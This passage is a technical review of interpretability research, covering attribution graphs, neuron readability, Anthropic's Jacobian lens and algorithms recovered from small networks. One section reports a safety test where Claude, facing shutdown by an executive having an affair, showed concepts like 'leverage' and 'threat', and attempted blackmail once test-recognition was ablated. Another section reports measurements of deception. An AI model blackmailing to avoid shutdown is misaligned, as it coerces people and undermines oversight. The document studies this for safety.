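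The method did about as well (78%) on questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears. It did much worse on questions about the founder of the company that makes a product (42%) and the first name of a painter (19%).

These results support the labels more than the two-step process. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo could swap the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination, and they counted the pair as a success if any of these swaps worked. They also adjusted the strength of the swap when the default failed. They treated the random features the same way, so the comparison is fair. But replacing the features for "Austin" with those for "Sacramento" would produce "Sacramento" even in a model that never represented a state. A test of the two-step claim should count only swaps of the state.

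### Neurons or learned features

Training a dictionary of millions of features is worthwhile only if the network's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Until recently, most researchers thought they were, and Ameisen and colleagues found evidence for this view. In their comparisons, transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and reproduced the model's behaviour better, even after the researchers set weak neuron activations to zero.

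In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known examples of neurons with several unrelated functions, including one in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

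Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures in language models to gradual growth. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron's triggers look unrelated to someone who sees only its final form. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

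*Media Monitor* also reports the replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

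Three weeks later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only a few of the many small MLPs in each layer on any token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect therefore comes from its rare strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best.

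An average over ordinary text can hide larger damage to particular abilities, because most words take little reasoning to predict. The paper's section title "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations" implies that removing the weak activations had harmed the model's reasoning. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers, so "double-negative" presumably means that both are negative. If reasoning depends on some of the weak activations, an account built only from the strong ones could omit part of the process that a high-level explanation is meant to describe.

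Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text makes the task easier. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. They still found some neurons that respond to more than one concept, including one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

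These findings may depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, but a description that fits a neuron on ordinary documents may fail in those cases.

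The Dallas claim depends less on the choice of unit than one would expect from the argument. Arora and colleagues built their graphs from neurons instead of dictionary features and still found groups of neurons for "Texas" and "say a capital". If neurons are readable, researchers don't have to train a dictionary or risk it working differently from the model. They still have to group the neurons and decide what process the groups carry out.

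### Interference weights

The connections between readable units may not be readable themselves. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and examined how it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

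Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight. Thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so a necessary connection also creates unnecessary ones. The model still works because other connections usually outweigh them. "E" did not score highest on any of the three paths to the output, but it won because it was the only continuation that scored fairly high on all three.

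A dictionary doesn't cause this problem, since "IN" and "utions" are ordinary tokens. The finding is also compatible with Goodfire's. Neurons could have clear functions and still have misleading connections, because they read from and write to the same stream.

Interference explains why attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. Ideally, researchers would read the connections between features once and be able to explain every input. But many strong connections join features that are never active together, and a list of the strongest would be full of them. A graph for one prompt leaves them out because it includes only active features. Olah, Turner and Conerly say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying such graphs.

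Turner and colleagues tried to remove it instead. They wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs in a one-layer model, which turned its 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But about half of the connections they sampled helped at least slightly on average, which left tens of millions to interpret even in a model this small. They think the best hope is to find better units than the features they used.

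### What a graph adds to a high-level claim

A feature graph can show where a network represents the variables in a high-level explanation. A group of features labelled "Texas" is a proposed map from activations to the variable "state". Unlike the subspaces that DAS finds, the group comes with evidence about what feeds into it and what it affects on an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues recommended this kind of evidence as a check on DAS.

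The graph leaves open which algorithm the groups carry out. In the Dallas graph, "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features and partly through direct connections to the output. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as two-step reasoning, but this pattern also resembles the earlier alternative in which the model never looks up a capital and only adds up scores.

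Suppose, as before, that the two contributions to "say Austin" are 2 and 3. With a threshold of 4, the feature needs both to activate, so it detects the combination of Texas and a capital. If the threshold were 1, either contribution would be enough, and the feature would only be adding up scores. The edges into "say Austin" are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to remove each contribution in turn and see whether the feature stays active.

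A single graph also does not show which inputs its explanation covers. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems, so they knew exactly which of those problems activated the "6 plus 9" feature. The possible wordings of questions about cities and states cannot all be listed, so a researcher who wants to extend the explanation beyond the Dallas prompt has to choose a sample of questions and test it on them.

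## Reading and swapping unspoken concepts in Claude

Researchers can also study how a model reasons without first listing its features. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They looked only for words that Claude was disposed to say, swapped one such word for another inside the model, and checked whether the answer changed as it should if the word were a step in the reasoning. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

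### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces those layers with an estimate of their average effect.

Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Later layers carry the change forward, and it shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is approximately

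$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The derivative here is a matrix called the Jacobian, written $D_{t \to t'}$. Each entry measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes general effects with local ones. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" makes Claude likelier to say "spider" at some point, but also likelier to say "8". In a text about garden pests, the same nudge would do little for "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, so that mainly the general effects remain:

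$$J_\ell = \text{mean of } D_{t \to t'} \text{ over all passages and all positions with } t' \ge t$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Ignoring the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of the activation with one row of $W_U J_\ell$. The row for "spider" is a direction, $v_{\text{spider}}$, and moving an activation along it makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

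*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic invited, explains why a derivative finds intermediate steps that the tuned lens misses. The tuned lens learns what usually follows from an activation, including what later layers will compute from it. The derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that later computation, so it mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

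### From spider to ant

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and Claude answers "8". To test whether the answer depends on "spider", Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lies along $v_{\text{spider}}$ and how much along $v_{\text{ant}}$, and exchanged the two amounts. If the amounts are $c_s$ and $c_a$, the new activation is

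$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

For example, if the amounts along the two directions were 5 and 1, the swap would add four times the difference between the directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers made the swap at every token position, Claude answered "6".

Unlike an interchange intervention, this swap needs no second run to supply the new value. It also avoids a weakness of DAS, which searches for a direction that makes the hypothesis succeed. The lens directions come from ordinary text and were not fitted to questions about legs.

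The same method works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, consistent with the rhyme planning that attribution graphs had revealed in an earlier model. Replacing the concept "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affects the words before it.

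In another test, Claude read a series of past choices that ended in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose A again or switch to B. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result.

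In longer calculations, the lens shows several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 at about 79% and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the calculation depended on these values at the same depths.

The sequence still doesn't show how Claude gets from 4 and 17 to 21. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for a similar sum showed parallel paths, one for the answer's rough size and one for its last digit, and both could contribute to a single "21" in the lens. Nanda points out more generally that the J-lens finds a model's variables but shows little about how the model computes them.

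### How often the swaps work

Gurnee and colleagues next tried 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top choice became the answer that matches the new intermediate. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If the swaps only damaged the model, they would rarely produce such specific answers.

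However, the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Nanda raises another possibility, the score-adding account from the Dallas example. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", Claude might simply add a general "Frenchness" to a general preference for capitals.

If either explanation were right, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both explanations. But when Nanda's team repeated the test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so score-adding may still explain some answers.

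The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other parts of the same representation. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they built a probe for the intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the activations on other prompts that implied the same intermediate, such as China, and subtracted the average over all intermediates. They then split this probe into a sum of 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

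| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The last row explains much of the result in the row above it. After the remainder is swapped, later layers can recompute the new concept and write it back into the lens directions. When the researchers prevented this, swapping the remainder had little effect. So on these prompts, a small part of the representation carries most of what later steps use.

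The lens directions can be expected to have some advantage, since the method selects directions that affect the output. But it selects $v_{\text{ant}}$ for making Claude say "ant", and the derivation doesn't guarantee that this direction will also make Claude say "6".

A value that the whole model shares should also affect the answers to many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101, but may also have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

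Swaps failed mostly when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped best, while number words were the weakest and swapped poorly. Claude may handle small numbers in another way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the words "three" or "seven", so a failed swap doesn't rule out an intermediate concept.

### Flexible and automatic tasks

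Claude can also use a piece of information without going through the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed questions about them. Claude then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

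The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, across eight passages. Someone reading only the lens would have concluded that Claude used it in every task. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes the result as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reporting and reasoning.

Line length gave an even clearer contrast. To wrap text at a fixed width, Claude has to track how many characters are in each line. While it continued an already wrapped passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across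 11 passages.

Besides swapping single concepts, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was already likely to say next. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but most predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

The damage varied across 14 tasks. Claude could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. It did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks such as translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on primary-school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. The researchers suggest that written steps reduce how much Claude has to hold internally.

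The division between flexible and automatic tasks is less clear than these examples suggest. The ablation hurt Claude's performance on free-answer trivia questions, although Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere list one-step factual recall as automatic. Most of the tasks it didn't disrupt also let Claude choose from options or text in the prompt, so part of the difference may be between selecting an answer and producing one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude has to produce text when it continues an ordinary passage, and the ablation left this ability mostly intact. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the lens directions. If "automatic" just means "unaffected by the ablation", the claim that the ablation doesn't affect automatic tasks is true by definition.

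Another test shows that the same concept can play different roles in earlier and later layers. It grew out of a suggestion by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told either to name the country it implied or to name a different one. Removing the concept "France" from the later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected Claude's answers when it was told to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was told to name a different one.

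### Concepts nobody asked about

Researchers can also use the lens to form hypotheses, because it lists words they didn't choose. In one safety test, Claude manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut Claude down is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "fake".

Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words to see whether recognising the test affected Claude's behaviour. The share of responses in which Claude said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect but notes a confound, because the removal also makes Claude less likely to write such words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

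If silent reasoning uses representations of things the model could say, then changing what Claude would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. The researchers tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone paused a task and asked it to. When the trained model was tested without being asked to reflect, its average dishonesty score on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model.

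In a second test, which gave Claude secret instructions to deceive users, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing such words raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement had other causes. Nanda likes the technique but doubts that it is much evidence about the lens in particular, since several other theories could have predicted the same result.

### Single words and noisy layers

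Like the logit and tuned lenses, the J-lens can only output single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", which a person has to connect. The paper's appendix proposes directions for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem.

Nanda's team applied the lens to Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. On ambiguous sentences, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does this mean", and suppressing their directions made the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but such a token would describe an operation the model is carrying out, which single English words may miss. An operation is closer to an algorithm than a variable like "spider" is.

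Even a perfect list of words would leave out how the words relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The researcher infers that relation from the prompt and then tests part of it with a swap. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mathematically traces the lens's readout to a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon. A word in the lens may therefore reflect upcoming text as well as a step in the current reasoning, which is another reason to test each word with an intervention.

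In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens shows mostly noise. Either these layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words, or the lens can't read it. *R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides evidence that the second explanation is partly right. Its R-lens differs from the original J-lens only in how the derivatives are calculated. It holds some factors constant so that errors build up less on the way back through the layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens but not until layer 14 with the J-lens. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. The improvement grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

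An October 2026 successor, the J++ lens, addresses a different source of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the J-lens's average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also includes the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

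These improvements make some conclusions from the original lens less certain. A concept may first appear in the J-lens well after the model computed it. When one concept appears before another, part of the gap may reflect how well the lens reads each layer.

### Replications on open models

Nanda's team replicated the paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 passages, so the findings probably don't depend on anything specific to Claude or Anthropic's code. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page also demonstrates the spider legs question on a Qwen model.

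*J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, describes a failed replication on the small and medium versions of GPT-2, which are much smaller and older than Claude. At nearly every layer, the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did, and using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. The J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next word through most of the network, so that result alone doesn't count against the method. But in GPT-2 it also did worse on a task where, according to the theory behind it, it should have done better. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large models and don't know whether small ones have the same organisation.

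A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed hints without saying so. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts in the transcript. The lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens did not flag hidden behaviour where there was none, an error Nanda had expected to be common.

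### Does Claude have a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their results through global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a limited shared space that makes selected information available to all of them. Whether Claude's computation is organised in this way is a broader question than whether it uses "spider" to reach "8".

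Several results fit the description. At most positions in the middle layers, only around 25 lens directions are active, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. When Claude reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it has read remain in the lens at any point. The MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads specialise in copying lens directions between positions.

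In another test, which didn't rely on the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. The lens's readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, so the boundary can't be entirely an artefact of the lens. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test because sudden, all-or-nothing entry is characteristic of the brain's workspace.

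Patrick Butlin and colleagues, mostly from the research nonprofit Eleos AI, separate three claims in the same set of commentaries. The weakest is that some representations are available for both reporting and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected stream, with shared rules for what enters and what happens next. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that a workspace connects separate modules and sends them all the same information. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown such modules exist.

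Butlin and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for part of the evidence. The lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so one would expect these directions to affect many parts of the model, even if each did so through its own mechanism. Nanda is persuaded that Claude has a working memory for intermediate values, but takes no strong position on whether it is a global workspace.

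The weakest claim is enough to explain the spider question. The stronger claims predict that unrelated tasks compete for the same limited space. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could hold two concepts in mind at once, but struggled with a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding an unrelated concept. Dehaene and Naccache describe the drop in performance as moderate, and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism that determines which concepts enter this space.

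## Recovering whole algorithms in small networks and game players

The J-lens can show that Claude reaches 21 on the way to 49, but not how it gets from 4 and 17 to 21. Researchers have also worked out how a few networks compute such intermediate results. Most of these networks are small, and each does one narrow task, such as adding, finding a path or playing a game.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose sharply to nearly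 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs, and finds the number at the resulting angle. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different spacing. On circle $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network uses $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

On circle 14, for example, each number is about 44.6° further round than the one before. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, the position of 37.

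The network does this in three steps:

1. The lookup table supplies the cosine and sine of each input's angle. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

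3. The output matrices give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ on each circle and add up the scores.

The cosine and sine of the summed angle are the intermediates. The score on each circle is highest when $c$ is the right answer, but one circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer may lie very close to the right one. On circle 14, 45 is only 3.2° from 37. The other circles separate them, as the scores for 100 + 50 show if we give all five circles equal weight:

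| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, reproduce with less than 0.55% error the matrix that maps neuron activations to output scores. When Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' activations along these directions, the predicted functions of $a+b$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

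Interventions, which didn't require training any probes, supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

Knowing the algorithm also helped explain grokking. The researchers measured the network's performance at each stage of training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised answers.

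### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks don't always add this way. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They call the first algorithm Clock and the second Pizza.

Both algorithms place the numbers on circles. Clock then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs, as in the identities above, whereas Pizza takes the point halfway between them:

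$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The second bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 each add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to identify the midpoint's line, much like finding the right slice of a pizza.

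Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The network makes up for this by using several circles.

This weakness gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. On one circle, the two algorithms score a possible answer $c$ as follows:

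$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In a network with attention weights fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores on each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. A standard transformer, whose scores fit the Clock formula better, got every sum right with three circles.

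Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two designs and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. Their explanation is that Clock must multiply two inputs, which attention makes easy, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can easily compute.

Networks of both kinds reached 100% accuracy, so their answers alone couldn't show which algorithm they used. Both kinds turn the numbers into angles and find the angle of the sum, but that description isn't detailed enough to predict that a Pizza network will be least certain about nearly opposite numbers. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

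A network can also look more complicated than it is. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found networks that seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had looked for frequencies suited to addition. If each number is written as a power of the same suitable base, multiplying the numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the frequencies are computed over the exponents, the network uses only a few. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, researchers found a simple structure once they looked for the right variables.

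*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar trigonometry in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures, so the circular method isn't limited to transformers that read symbols.

### Finding paths in trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights to write out the path from a tree's root to a goal node. Each tree has 16 nodes, and the prompt lists its edges as parent-child pairs, followed by the goal and the root. On 15,000 new trees, the model got the whole path right 99.7% of the time.

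It is hard to find the way down from the root, because the path may branch at every node. It is easier to start from the goal, since each node has only one parent, and this is what the network does. Suppose the path is A → B → D → G, where A is the root and G is the goal:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent to the position of its child, and copies the goal, G, to the last position.
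2. In layer 2, the head finds the edge whose child is G and copies its parent, D, to the last position.
3. In layer 3, the head does the same for D and finds B, and in layer 4 it finds A.

The network can now output "B", because B is the node just below A on this path. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so six layers can climb at most five edges.

The evidence for the first step comes from linear probes trained to read an edge's parent and child from the child's position. They scored 0.11 out of 1 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it.

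To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which makes swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 3 only finds the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. They swapped these outputs, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. A head that did nothing would also pass this test, but the heads can't all do nothing, because only attention can move information between positions and each layer has just one head.

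For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins them at the last position. A probe read these partial paths with a score of 0.93. Replacing them with partial paths from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a significant effect beyond that.

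The network also has a fallback in the heads of its last two layers. The researchers read the weights of these heads and found that they favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away, because a node without children can't lead to it.

The full explanation is therefore an algorithm with a depth limit, a way to extend that limit, and a heuristic for hard cases. The researchers established it only for prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards, although they had trained the network on lists in random order. Preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

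Transformers can also get around the depth limit by writing out their steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that find paths in trees. The model writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it.

### Look-ahead in chess

These networks exist only for research. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with an explicit search through possible moves, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers, treats each square of the board like a token, and chooses a move in one forward pass.

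To test whether the network computes future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position, the researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's follow-up to the opponent's reply.

Two kinds of intervention suggested that the network uses the third move to choose the first:

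- **Activation patching.** The researchers changed a detail of the board that mattered to Leela but not to the weaker network, and copied activations from the changed board one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55.
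- **Ablation.** One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

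Jenner and colleagues did not recover the algorithm from the weights, so this is evidence of one step in a process rather than a full explanation. Their puzzles were also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

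Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding to the fifth move and found weaker signs of the seventh. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other, which suggests that it considers both lines. But the results depended strongly on the type of puzzle, and Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

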